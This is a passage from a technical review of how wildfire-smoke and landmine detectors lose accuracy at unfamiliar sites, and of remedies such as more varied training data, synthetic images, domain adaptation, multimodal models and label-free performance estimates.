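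On a mixed international test set, the model trained only on American images scored 19 points below the full model on small plumes and 17 points below on large ones. On medium plumes the gap was less than 3 points (62.5% against 65.3%), and the American-only model matched a model trained on 40% of the international collection, or about 24,000 images. If geography were the main problem, the score on medium plumes should have dropped too. Some test images are American, which helps this model, but it would help with plumes of every size.

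Differences in labelling could also raise scores on the international sample. The team used models to suggest outlines for much of the smoke and had people check them, while SmokeSeg kept its original outlines. A model trained on the team's outlines may learn their conventions, such as how far into the haze to draw the edge of a thin plume, and score a few points higher on test images labelled the same way.

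### New fires on familiar cameras

Much American research on smoke detection uses FIgLib, a public library of fire sequences from the HPWREN cameras. By late 2021 it held sequences of 315 fires from 101 cameras. Each sequence usually has one image a minute, from 40 minutes before the fire starts to 40 minutes after. An early classifier trained on FIgLib reached 91% accuracy on 250 hand-picked test images, but these showed the same fires as the training images, and some test and training images were taken only ten minutes apart.

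For a later classifier, SmokeyNet, each fire was assigned entirely to training, validation or testing. It reached 83.5% accuracy on 62 unseen fires, with a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 76.5%. The 7.5-point gap between the two models is in the expected direction, but it does not measure the effect of the split because the models themselves differ.

SmokeyNet's lower score does not necessarily mean that it generalises badly. Three people experienced in the task averaged 78.5% accuracy on one image from each of the same 62 fires. The expert who labelled the fires could use later frames to find the first trace of smoke, while the participants saw only the current frame and the one before it. Much of the remaining error probably comes from smoke too faint to recognise without hindsight.

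SmokeyNet's training and test sets also contain different fires but can share cameras, so a test fire may burn on a hillside that appears in the training images. Its developers also removed night fires and black-and-white images from the data. The early classifier had no such advantage when its developers ran it on 65 cameras for nine days in October 2019, and only 21% of its notifications showed real fires. Fires are rare, which could explain most of that low precision even if unfamiliar scenery had no effect.

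### The same scenes with altered images

A different approach is to keep the scene and change the picture. Ide and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, trained two detectors, a small YOLOv8 model and the transformer RT-DETR, on the *Nemo* images. They tested both on 1,661 unedited pictures from the HPWREN cameras, where YOLOv8 scored 39.0% mAP@50:95 and RT-DETR 32.2%. They then added random noise to every test image:

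x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here x is the original image, r is noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, σ is the standard deviation of the image's pixel values, and a is the noise level. At a noise level of 0.21, YOLOv8 lost 51% of its score and RT-DETR lost 87%, which leaves them at about 19% and 4%. To a person, the altered images looked slightly dimmer and otherwise almost the same. (The formula does darken them, since it multiplies every original pixel value by 0.79, so the test combines dimming with noise.)

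The two models also failed in different ways. YOLOv8 tended to detect smoke only once it was clearly white, which would lead to missed fires, while RT-DETR began to detect smoke in empty sky, which would cause false alarms. The place, camera and labels stayed the same, so the whole loss comes from the change in the image. The experiment does not show how much noise of this kind a real camera adds.

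Pasted clouds did much less harm, at least by one measure. Ide and Yang put a cloud of 25 by 25 pixels at each of 625 positions in every test image, for more than a million placements in total. YOLOv8 drew a box that closely matched the cloud 32 times, and RT-DETR 98 times. These counts leave out larger boxes that contained both cloud and smoke. Ide and Yang also report that a cloud changed the result for the whole image about 50% of the time for YOLOv8 and 34% for RT-DETR. These two rates are hard to use because Ide and Yang's formulas count missed fires that became detections, but they discuss the rates as detections that were lost.

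Most of the false boxes were in a band across the middle of the image, where smoke usually appears in the HPWREN pictures. The models may have learned to associate that height in the frame with smoke. If so, tilting the camera differently could lower their scores even in the same valley.

### One mine plot and wholly withheld scenes

*Advancements in Landmine Detection* (Heuschmid, Wacker and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,700 thermal images taken from a drone and reports a test accuracy of 96.14%, barely below the training accuracy of 96.97%. The number of images, the drone and the camera all match those in *Dataset of thermographic images for the detection of buried landmines* (Tenorio-Tamayo, Forero-Ramírez and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public dataset. If the images are the same, they all show a single 10-by-10-metre plot in Cali, Colombia.

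Tenorio-Tamayo and colleagues divided the plot into nine zones. Eight held one imitation mine each, at depths from 0 to 10 centimetres, and one held none. They flew on three days, in clear weather between 17:00 and 18:00. Over each zone, the drone took pictures at every metre from 10 metres down to 2, then hovered at 1 metre and took 11 more, one per second. However these images are split, they can't show how well a detector works in a new place, because the training and test sets would share the same soil, time of day and type of mine, and probably the same individual mines.

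The balance between images with and without mines also makes high accuracy easier to reach. If the images are spread evenly over the nine zones and each counts as one example, a model that labelled every image "mine" would be right 89% of the time. Broderick and McConnell (2025), in *Optimizing Detection Reliability in Safety-Critical Computer Vision*, trained a YOLOv8 model on the Cali images and reached 90% accuracy and 92% precision. They expected it to generalise poorly to other environments because its training images showed one type of mine and very little variety of terrain.

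In the butterfly-mine test mentioned earlier, from *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), accuracy fell from 99.3% on partially withheld images to 71.5% on completely withheld ones. According to *Joint Fusion and Detection via Deep Learning in UAV-Borne Multispectral Sensing*, this test used only visible-light images, so thermal crossover cannot explain the fall. Heuschmid and colleagues' 96.14% should be compared with the 99.3%, because both come from ground at least partly covered by the training data. Their data contain no equivalent figure for completely withheld images.

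More recent work on the same kind of mine found a smaller drop in performance. Researchers at Binghamton University trained a newer YOLO model and tested it on a separate data collection, with one inert mine and a set of painted, 3D-printed replicas. On the replicas, precision, recall and mAP were between 75% and 80%, according to R&D World, and the real mine was slightly harder to identify. On validation images, versions of the model had a precision of 78% to 91% and a recall of 76% to 88%. The loss therefore ranges from almost nothing to about 15 points, depending on the version. The separate collection came from a different flight, but the ground may still resemble the ground in the training images.

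### Recall as a function of vegetation

A single score for a new site does not help anyone predict the score at the next one. Baur's group addressed this in 2024 by fitting recall against vegetation cover with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and mapping the result over eight minefield environments. In general form, such a curve is

recall = R / (1 + e^(k(v − m)))

where v is the percentage of vegetation cover, R is the recall on bare ground, m is the cover at which recall has fallen to half of R, and k sets how steep the fall is. (The match with bare ground is approximate, but close when m is large and the curve is steep.) Suppose R is 0.9, m is 50 and k is 0.1. Recall would be 0.88 at 10% cover, 0.79 at 30%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.11 at 70%.

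With a curve like this, the effect of extra vegetation depends on how much is already there. Recall falls by 9 points as cover rises from 10% to 30%, and by another 34 as it rises from 30% to 50%. A detector could therefore do well at two sparse sites and fail at a third that looks only somewhat greener. The same map can also help a team choose a season for its survey, because cover changes through the year. But sites differ in more than vegetation, and the curve doesn't show how recall changes with unfamiliar soil or a type of mine that was not in the training set.

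### Camera traps and eight months of thermal video

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the effect of place more cleanly, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Its models were trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from new locations. A species classifier's error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and lowered these rates to about 8% and 20%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. A detector that only had to find animals, without naming the species, lost much less at new locations, roughly six or seven points of mean average precision (mAP).

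This work led to larger tests, including the iWildCam task in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift. The task covers 323 camera traps. A model with standard training was 75.7% accurate at familiar cameras and 71.6% accurate at new ones. Its macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, fell further, from 47.0% to 31.0%. Accuracy depends mostly on common animals, so errors on rare ones have little effect on it. Later models raised both F1 scores, but a gap remained.

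*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of changing seasons at a single location, testing several models for detecting objects and unusual events on eight months of thermal surveillance video. Performance varied most closely with temperature, humidity, the cycle of day and night, and the amount of activity in view. Identifying the points where conditions had drifted and retraining the models with new images improved later performance by an average of 25%. A similar but smaller gain appeared at the mine plot in Leavenworth, Kansas, where detectors trained on images from several times of year did 1.8% to 9.6% better than those trained on a single season.

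### Which comparisons isolate the place

| Comparison | Familiar images | New images | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight wildfire classifiers, Hamdan and colleagues | 93.7% accuracy | 87.4% accuracy | Cameras, viewpoints, mix of images, labelling |
| Butterfly mines, Baur and colleagues | 99.3% accuracy | 71.5% accuracy | The familiar test partly overlaps the training data |
| Camera traps, Beery and colleagues | 81% accuracy | 59% accuracy | Mix of species |
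| iWildCam in *WILDS* | 47.0% macro F1 | 31.0% macro F1 | Mix of species, some equipment |
| YOLOv8 with added noise, Ide and Yang | 39.0% mAP@50:95 | 19.2% mAP@50:95 | Only the image changes, not the place |

The 2018 camera-trap test best isolates the effect of location, because one project supplied and labelled the pictures from both the familiar and the unfamiliar locations. No wildfire or mine study isolates it as well. Even the test that moved mine detectors from Italy to the United States changed several other conditions too.

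The falls in the table are also hard to rank because they start from different levels. Error rates roughly doubled for the wildfire classifiers, from 6.3% to 12.6%, and for the camera-trap classifier, from 19% to 41%. The butterfly-mine detector's error rate rose about fortyfold, from 0.7% to 28.5%, mostly because the starting figure was so small. Overlap with the training data probably made that figure too low, so the 71.5% the detector still got right is the more informative number.

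A new site may also be harder than the old one. A team can check this by training a second model on labelled images from the new site and testing it there on different days. If the original detector scores 70% at the new site and the local model scores 75%, unfamiliarity accounts for only about 5 points, and the rest of any fall comes from fainter smoke, thicker grass or poorer images. If the local model scores 95%, the hazards are visible and the original detector has failed to recognise them. None of the wildfire and mine studies here includes this control with equal amounts of training data. It requires many labelled images from the new site, which a team about to deploy there usually lacks.

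## The case for more varied training data and larger pretrained models

Many dataset builders think detectors usually fail at new sites because their training images did not cover the conditions there. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* argues that existing datasets are too small, contain too few real images and cover too narrow a geographic range, which makes "the construction of a large-scale, international, real-world dataset essential". Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos say in *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection* that a lack of reliable labels for faint early smoke leaves models "brittle under real-world domain shift".

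The argument has some force because distribution shift depends on the training set. Moving from Italy to the United States is a shift for a detector trained only in Italy, but may not be for one trained in both countries. If a fog bank or an unfamiliar gravel causes errors, developers can also collect pictures of it to train on.

### Collecting across regions and seasons

Training on more varied images makes shortcuts less accurate. In the earlier example, a classifier that used only the colour of the ridge was right on 90% of the images. If a team adds an equally large collection from a region where ridge colour has no relation to smoke, the colour rule is right on only 50% of the new images and 70% of the combined set. The classifier is then more likely to learn to detect the smoke itself. Adding more images from the first region would not have this effect.

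The Finnish and Australian tests support using more varied training data. Training on a slightly smaller international sample gave scores 6 to 8 points higher than training on American images, although differences in labelling may explain some of the gain.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested a larger expansion of the training data. They first trained two detectors, RT-DETR and YOLOv11x, on about 51,000 images from two collections, one French and one that *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* lists as Brazilian. They then trained new versions on about 171,000 images, adding ALERTCalifornia video and FIgLib sequences from 2016 to 2021. They tested the detectors on 144 FIgLib sequences from 2023 to 2025, all containing a fire.

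| Detector and training data | Fire detected | False alarm | No detection | Mean delay after ignition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, two sources | 96 | 37 | 13 | 5.6 min |
| RT-DETR, four sources | 111 | 10 | 23 | 7.0 min |
| YOLOv11x, two sources | 104 | 18 | 22 | 8.6 min |
| YOLOv11x, four sources | 110 | 4 | 30 | 10.8 min |

The number of sequences with false alarms fell by about three quarters for both detectors, but both also missed more fires and took longer to detect the rest. Three of the four rows add up to 144 (the first adds up to 146), so each sequence apparently appears in only one column. A sequence with an early false alarm would then not appear under "no detection" even if the detector later missed the fire. Among sequences without false alarms, the share of fires missed still rose, from 12% to 17% for RT-DETR and from 17% to 21% for YOLOv11x.

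The new versions may simply require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Nagaraja and colleagues report results only at a threshold of 0.3, and a lower one might recover some of the missed fires but cause more false alarms. The added data also include older footage from the camera network used in the test, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding local footage. The benefit might be smaller in a third, unfamiliar region.

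### Hard negatives and augmentation

To collect hard negatives, a team can run its detector over footage known to be free of smoke and save every image that triggers an alarm. The fire sequences in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021) are a good source because the frames from before each fire contain strong glare and misleading haze but no smoke. The same ridge appears with and without smoke, so a model cannot determine the correct label from the ridge alone.

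The collages in *Nemo* apply a similar idea within one image, because training penalises any box the model draws in the smoke-free part. Every collage contains a labelled object, so collages also work with training software that cannot use images without boxes.

Each false alarm that an operator dismisses becomes a labelled hard negative, so a working camera network collects these examples during normal use. Missed fires leave no such record unless someone later matches fire reports to the footage. Retraining only on operators' decisions would therefore give the detector many examples of false alarms but few of the smoke it misses.

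Augmentation creates altered copies of existing images, for example by flipping, cropping, resizing, blurring or changing the brightness. The software adjusts the bounding boxes to match, so the copies need no new labelling. This works well for variation that developers can anticipate and imitate, such as a drone flying higher than planned, but changing the brightness of Italian grass does not make it look like American scrub. Alterations can also make a label misleading. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that random colour changes may make clouds resemble smoke, which would teach the model to confuse the two.

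### Synthetic smoke and rendered scenes

Synthetic images promise labelled hazards in any setting. To paste smoke onto a photograph, software computes each pixel as

new pixel = α × smoke + (1 − α) × background

where α is the opacity of the smoke, from 0 to 1. The map of α also shows exactly where the smoke is, so the label comes free. Gaba took smoke photographed against a white background, used image brightness as a stand-in for α, and pasted the smoke onto smoke-free ALERTCalifornia images. The smoke varied in size, shape, direction, colour and transparency.

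Models trained on these images performed so poorly on real smoke that Gaba judged it impractical to use the synthetic data directly. Gaba then tried to make the smoke more realistic. Style transfer, which applies the texture of one image to another, left sharp edges around the plumes. Pix2Pix, a network that turned outlines into smoke images, produced hazy pictures with visible flaws. CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of unpaired images, also added flaws and reduced image quality. Image matting, which estimates α from photographs of real smoke, looked more promising, but someone first had to mark the certain and uncertain areas of each plume by hand.

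These four methods date from 2015 to 2017, so their failure says little about what newer image generators could do.

Rendered scenes go further by generating the whole image from a model of the terrain, the sun and the camera. For mines, developers could use heat simulations like those described earlier to render a buried mine at any hour and in any soil. But the images would contain the simulation's errors. For example, wet soil strengthened the contrast in the Kuwait simulation but usually weakened it in the Army's tests with real buried objects. A detector trained on the simulated images could learn to rely on strong contrast in wet soil, which is usually missing in the field.

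### Unsupervised domain adaptation

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled images from one setting, such as synthetic smoke, together with unlabelled images from another, such as real cameras. Gaba tested two versions of it. AdaptSegNet trains two networks against each other. The first, G, gives every pixel a probability of being smoke. The second, D, looks only at the resulting map and estimates the probability that it came from a synthetic image. In its basic form, G minimises

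L = L_seg + λ × L_adv

L_seg is the average of −log(p) over the pixels of the synthetic images, where p is the probability that G gives to the correct label. L_adv is −log D(G(x)) for a real image x, which is small when D gives the map a high probability of being synthetic. D is trained to distinguish the maps by minimising −log D(G(s)) − log(1 − D(G(x))), where s is a synthetic image. Gaba set λ to 0.1. If D gives a real image's map a 10% chance of being synthetic, L_adv is 2.3 and adds 0.23 to the total. If G's output changes enough to raise that chance to 50%, L_adv adds only 0.07.

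AdvEnt uses the same contest but gives D a map of how uncertain G is at each pixel.

The weakness of both methods is that L_adv does not depend on where the real smoke is. Suppose the pasted plumes fill 10% of each synthetic image and real plumes fill 1% of each real image. D can then distinguish the real images' maps by their smaller smoke areas, and G can make them harder to distinguish by marking haze as smoke.

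Gaba drew outlines on 400 real smoke images to measure the results. AdaptSegNet reached a mean IoU of 6.75% and AdvEnt 3.74%. Two equal-sized areas with an IoU of 6.75% share only about an eighth of their area. Gaba gives no score for a model without adaptation, so the figures do not show whether adaptation helped.

### Fine-tuning on labelled images from the new site

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small set of new labelled images, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. Gaba fine-tuned a third network, U-Net, on 80% of the labelled real images and tested it on the rest, and it reached a mean IoU of 19.24%. This is almost three times AdaptSegNet's score, but the two scores come from different networks, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

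Gaba intended this result as an estimate of the best that adaptation could achieve, and it is still low. The SegFormer trained on nearly 60,000 international images reached 61.7% even on small plumes. The two results come from different test images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few hundred labelled images cannot replace a large real collection.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the hazard at the new site. A mine-clearance team can place inert mines there and photograph them in a day, but a fire agency may wait years for enough fires in one valley. The agency can collect images of local fog, dust and cloud immediately, and training on them should reduce false alarms more than missed fires. Both groups need separate images to test the fine-tuned detector.

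### General multimodal models

Larger pretrained models are another way to get wide coverage. A general multimodal model takes images and text as input and produces text, and its training data is far more varied than any smoke dataset. An operator can ask it whether a frame shows smoke without first training it for that task.

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six such models on 224 FIgLib frames, half with smoke and half without. The frames came from 28 camera sequences covering 17 fires between January and September 2026. The team excluded frames within three minutes of the first visible smoke. They showed each model a frame alone and then together with a smoke-free reference frame taken earlier by the same camera. They did not score the 28 reference frames, which left 112 frames with smoke and 84 without.

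| Model | Recall, frame alone | Recall with reference | False alarms out of 84, frame alone | False alarms out of 84, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.554 | 0.616 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.607 | 0.643 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.545 | 0.732 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.643 | 0.741 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.545 | 0.616 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.509 | 0.554 | 2 | 5 |

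Adding the reference frame raised the range of recall across models from 0.509–0.643 to 0.554–0.741. Each model found between 4 and 21 more smoke frames and lost none that it had found before. False alarms increased for four models and stayed at zero for the other two. The highest false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 6.0% of clear frames. If one frame from a camera were analysed every minute, those rates would mean about 34 and 86 raw false alarms a day.

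These are respectable results for models not trained specifically for the task. Given only four smoke frames from each of the 28 sequences, and classifying each frame separately, the six models found smoke in at least one frame in 20 to 24 sequences (71% to 86%). Nagaraja and colleagues' specialised detectors, trained on all four sources, found 76% to 77% of their fires with up to 40 frames per sequence. The fires and scoring rules differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

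The general models were weakest in the first ten minutes after smoke appeared, when an alarm would be most useful. In that period, they detected smoke in only 25% to 50% of frames without a reference and 36% to 57% with one.

AI4Fire is not a confirmed site-held-out test. The FIgLib index has been public since 2020, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the frames are newer than the models' training data. They list contamination (the presence of test material in the training data) as unmeasured. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* notes that the cameras keep the same views for years, so a model that had never seen the 2026 fires could still have seen older pictures of the same hillsides.

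The study by Zhao and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that a larger model is always better. They ran the same test on ten more models that accept images, including three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Without the reference frame, recall was 0.536 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.589 for the 12-billion model and 0.554 for the 27-billion model. With the reference frame, the largest of the three had the most false alarms, on 25% of clear frames. The team's literature survey includes ForestFireVLM, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on forest-fire scenes, which scored 76.6% on a test of such scenes, against 65.5% for the general model Gemini 2.0 Pro.

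### Why an earlier view of the same scene helps

With a single frame, a model can only assess whether a pale patch looks like smoke. With an earlier frame, it can also check whether the patch is new. Haze, bare rock or steam from a power station that appears in both frames is probably not a new fire. A faint smudge that appears only in the later frame is stronger evidence of fire than the same smudge in a single frame. The earlier frame thus gives the model some information about the site without retraining.

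Change between frames is not enough to identify smoke, because clouds and shadows also move. Zhao and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that raised an alarm when the average brightness difference between two frames was large. The program found 92% of the smoke frames but raised false alarms on 43% of the clear ones.

The first version of the experiment had a flaw that could have inflated the gains. The reference frame came 9 to 30 minutes before each clear frame but 44 to 80 minutes before each smoke frame, and every image showed the time, so a model could have answered correctly from the gap alone. The team reran the test on 168 frames with the times hidden and gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes for both kinds of frame. Average recall across the six models still rose by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 10.2), compared with 8.1 points for the same frames in the first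 version. The brightness program fell to 53.6% accuracy, close to chance, and every model beat it by at least 19 points.

The gain varied by model, from 13.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a slight loss for Llama 4 Maverick. Some timing clues may also remain, because the references for clear frames came from about 40 minutes before the smoke appeared and those for smoke frames from about five minutes before.

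A fixed smoke camera can supply a reference frame with almost no extra effort. A drone would have to fly the same route twice to get one, and a demining team rarely has pictures of the ground from before someone laid the mines.

### The limits of coverage

Each condition that varies multiplies the number of combinations to photograph, which soon exceeds what anyone can collect. If a team divides vegetation, soil moisture, time of day, season, weather and distance into five levels each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and collecting ten images of each would require about 156,000 images. A seventh condition with five levels raises the total to about 781,000. Ordinary collection also favours common conditions, so most of the images would cover only a small share of the combinations.

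Dataset builders can reply that a model does not need to see every combination. If it has learned to find mines on gravel and to ignore long shadows, it may well find mines on gravel with long shadows. In the best case, the team needs to cover only 30 separate levels well.

That reply works when the conditions act independently, but some do not. In the Kuwait simulation, contrast was strong in wet soil at 9:00 and in dry soil at 15:00, but vanished in wet soil at 15:00. Training on pictures of the first two cases does not prepare a detector for the third, and adding pictures of the third would not help, because the signal is missing from the image. Some smoke failures may have the same cause. Of the 30 fires that Nagaraja and colleagues' four-source YOLOv11x missed, 14 began at night, even though the training data included labelled smoke at night. An ordinary camera may record too little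 light for any model to find the smoke. Another seven misses happened in clear daylight, where better training is more likely to help.

A test split drawn from a broad dataset also cannot establish how well a detector will work in the field. YOLOv11x scored 54.5% mAP@50:95 when trained on two sources and 88.0% when trained on four, each time on a random test split of its own training collection. On the later FIgLib sequences, the number of fires it detected rose only from 104 to 110. The two split scores come from different test images, and the larger collection is mostly video, where a test frame can have a near-duplicate in the training set. The split scores alone would suggest a much larger improvement in the field than the later sequences showed.

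There is still a practical case for collecting more data. False alarms fell substantially on the later sequences, and the international smoke sample improved scores in two countries without requiring more images. Labelling is also getting faster. Nagaraja and colleagues used SAM2, a model that follows an object's outline through a video, and ran the FIgLib sequences backwards so that it could trace clearly visible smoke back to its first faint appearance. In one example, SAM2 labelled smoke two minutes earlier in the sequence than their own detector first found it. People then checked the results to remove clouds labelled as smoke, which takes far less time than drawing every box by hand.

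More varied training data is a sensible first remedy when a detector misreads a visible hazard. But even if the detector's average performance improves across many known sites, a team about to deploy it at a new site still has to estimate or measure its error rate there.

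## The case for estimating performance from unlabelled images of the new site

A team arriving at a new site usually has many images of it, but none with the hazards marked. Label-free estimates use those images to predict how well a detector will work there. They need no test fires or inert mines, they can cover every hour and season in the images, and the team can repeat them after the first snow. The team can also make them before any field trial, while it is still choosing a detector and deciding where to test it.

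This approach estimates a detector's error rate from signs that accompany errors. On unfamiliar images, different models' predictions tend to differ more often, confidence scores tend to be lower, and predicted boxes tend to shift when the image changes slightly. If these signs closely follow the error rate at labelled sites, they may also help estimate it at an unlabelled one. Most of the research concerns classifiers, so the basic methods predict accuracy rather than recall or precision.

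### Trends in accuracy and agreement

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how closely accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on new ones. They tested each model on both kinds of image and plotted one score against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

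Here a is the slope of the line and b is its intercept. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, which would bunch together and make the line curve if plotted as plain percentages.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the transformed new scores that the line accounts for.

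| Familiar images | New images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A fresh set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | Camera traps at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
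| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Camera traps at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

More training data, longer training or different settings usually moved a model along the line. A team that knew the line for its new site could therefore estimate a model's accuracy there from its accuracy at the old site.

Fitting that line normally requires labels from the new site. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses the agreement between two models, the share of images on which they give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. The paper found that where accuracies follow a line, agreements do too, with largely the same slope and intercept. A team can therefore train several models on old-site images, measure how often each pair agrees at each site, fit a line through those points and use it to estimate a model's accuracy at the new site from its accuracy at the old one.

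Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the old images and 77% of the new ones, and another pair on 97% and 90%. After the probit transformation, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.91 and an intercept of about −0.42. A classifier that is 95% accurate at the old site should then be about 86% accurate at the new one. In practice, a team would use many pairs. If the agreements do not fall on a line, the team has reason to distrust the estimate before labelling any of the new images. The researchers do not claim that the relation holds for every shift.

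### Average thresholded confidence

A team with only one model can estimate accuracy from that model's confidence scores. The simplest estimate is their average, so a mean score of 0.9 predicts 90% accuracy. But this works only if predictions scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time at the new site, and an earlier section explained why they may not be.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which does not take the scores at face value. It first finds a threshold t on labelled old-site images that the model did not train on, so that

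share of old-site images with s < t = error rate at the old site

and then applies the same threshold at the new site:

estimated error rate at the new site = share of new-site images with s < t

Here s is the model's confidence in its answer. It can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy, Σ p log p over the classes, which is highest when the model assigns all the probability to one class.

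Suppose a smoke classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 frames from the old site. The team sets a confidence threshold t so that 900 of these frames score above it. If 720 of 1,000 unlabelled frames from the new site score above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy at the new site is 72%.

The classifier will get some frames above the threshold wrong and some below it right. The estimate is exact when these two groups are the same size. The choice of threshold t makes them equal in size at the old site, and the method assumes that they stay equal at the new one.

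Garg and colleagues tested this method on artificially damaged images, newly collected versions of old datasets, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and real-world shifts from *WILDS*, the benchmark collection that includes the camera-trap task. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The assumption fails when a model is overconfident on new backgrounds. Suppose pale dust at the new site activates the same filters as smoke, so that 850 of 1,000 frames score above t but the classifier is right on only 600. At least 250 of the 850 are then wrong, and the accuracy estimate of 85% is 25 percentage points too high. Without labels, the team could not use the scores to distinguish this site from one where the classifier was right on 850 frames.

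With a detector that draws boxes, a team can apply the threshold to boxes instead of whole frames, but this estimates only precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Recall remains unknown because a mine with no box has no confidence score.

Classifying whole frames gives every frame a score, but accuracy is a poor measure when hazards are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 cameras, ten fires a day that each stayed in view for an hour would appear in 600 of 1.44 million frames. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.96% accurate, and an accuracy estimate that was off by even one percentage point would be too imprecise to tell it apart from a perfect one.

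### Stable boxes and the Cumulative Consensus Score

Several methods estimate performance from the bounding boxes themselves. Yang and colleagues' Box Stability Score (2024) measures how far a detector's boxes move when part of its internal features is randomly switched off. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, note that this method requires access to the model's internals and mainly helps developers choose among models during training. Their own score needs only the boxes.

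To calculate it, software makes nine slightly altered copies of each image by changing the brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour, or by adding mild blur or noise. None of these changes moves an object, so a good detector should draw its boxes in the same places each time. The software pairs up boxes from two copies, ignores overlaps with an IoU of 0.5 or less, and averages the IoU of the remaining pairs:

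γᵢⱼ = average IoU of the matched boxes in copies i and j

CCS = average of γᵢⱼ over all pairs of different copies

Manoharan and colleagues give an example with three copies. The first and second have two matched boxes, with IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60, so their γ is 0.58. The second and third have one match, with an IoU of 0.59, so their γ is 0.59. The first and third overlap by only 0.47, which counts as 0. The score is the average of these three values, about 0.39. The third copy has lost one of the second copy's two boxes, but this does not lower their γ, because γ averages only matched boxes. A detector that found a second mine in some copies and missed it in others could therefore still score well.

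The team trained detectors to find cars and trucks in Open Images, a collection of general photographs, and tested them on 1,000 street scenes from another dataset, KITTI. For their main pair, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, the detector with the higher consensus score on a scene also had the higher F1 score 95.4% of the time. The detector with the higher average confidence had the higher F1 score only 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

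The 95.4% agreement covers only 130 of the 1,000 scenes. Manoharan and colleagues set aside the other 870 because the detectors differed too little in consensus, F1 score or both. They also used F1 scores to set the cut-off for differences in consensus, which requires labels that a team at a new site lacks. A looser cut-off kept almost twice as many of the scenes with a clear F1 difference, but agreement fell to 75%. Agreement also varied between pairs of detectors, at 91% for Faster R-CNN against another detector, SSD, but 73% for a briefly trained Faster R-CNN against a fully trained one.

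Even a reliable consensus score would only indicate which detector is better, not each detector's recall or false alarm rate. Estimating those rates requires a method that has learned how changes in an image affect them.

### Predicting recall and false alarms at every threshold

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Yoo and colleagues that estimates a detector's performance from the consistency and reliability of its predictions. Becker and colleagues go further and try to predict recall, precision and false positives at every threshold from a single unlabelled image.

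The researchers took photographs from COCO, a large public dataset, and damaged them in 17 ways, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression. They then ran a small YOLO person detector on the damaged photographs. The original labels still applied, so they could measure the detector's performance under each kind of damage at every threshold. Finally, they trained a second, smaller network, the monitor, to predict those results from the detector's internal response to one image.

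On new photographs with the same kinds of damage, the predicted precision-recall curves differed from the true ones by 0.054 on average. A baseline that always predicted the average curve was off by 0.128. Averaging the predictions from 32 images reduced the monitor's error to 0.044, and using more images hardly helped, so most of the remaining error was systematic.

A new site may differ in ways that nobody simulated. Becker and colleagues tested this case by leaving one kind of damage out of the monitor's training. The table gives the error in the precision-recall curve.

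| Damage in the test images | Monitor trained with it | Monitor trained without it | Baseline that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| Glass blur | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

The monitor worked fairly well on images with unfamiliar noise or fog, perhaps because other kinds of damage in its training images had similar effects. It did worse than the baseline on images with unfamiliar glass blur. A team could not tell in advance which of these cases its site resembled.

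Combinations of damage were harder than single kinds, as they were for training data. A version of the monitor trained on 307 conditions had an error of 0.045, averaged over three kinds of curve, for single kinds of damage at new strengths. The error rose to 0.080 for two kinds at once, still far below the baseline's 0.211.

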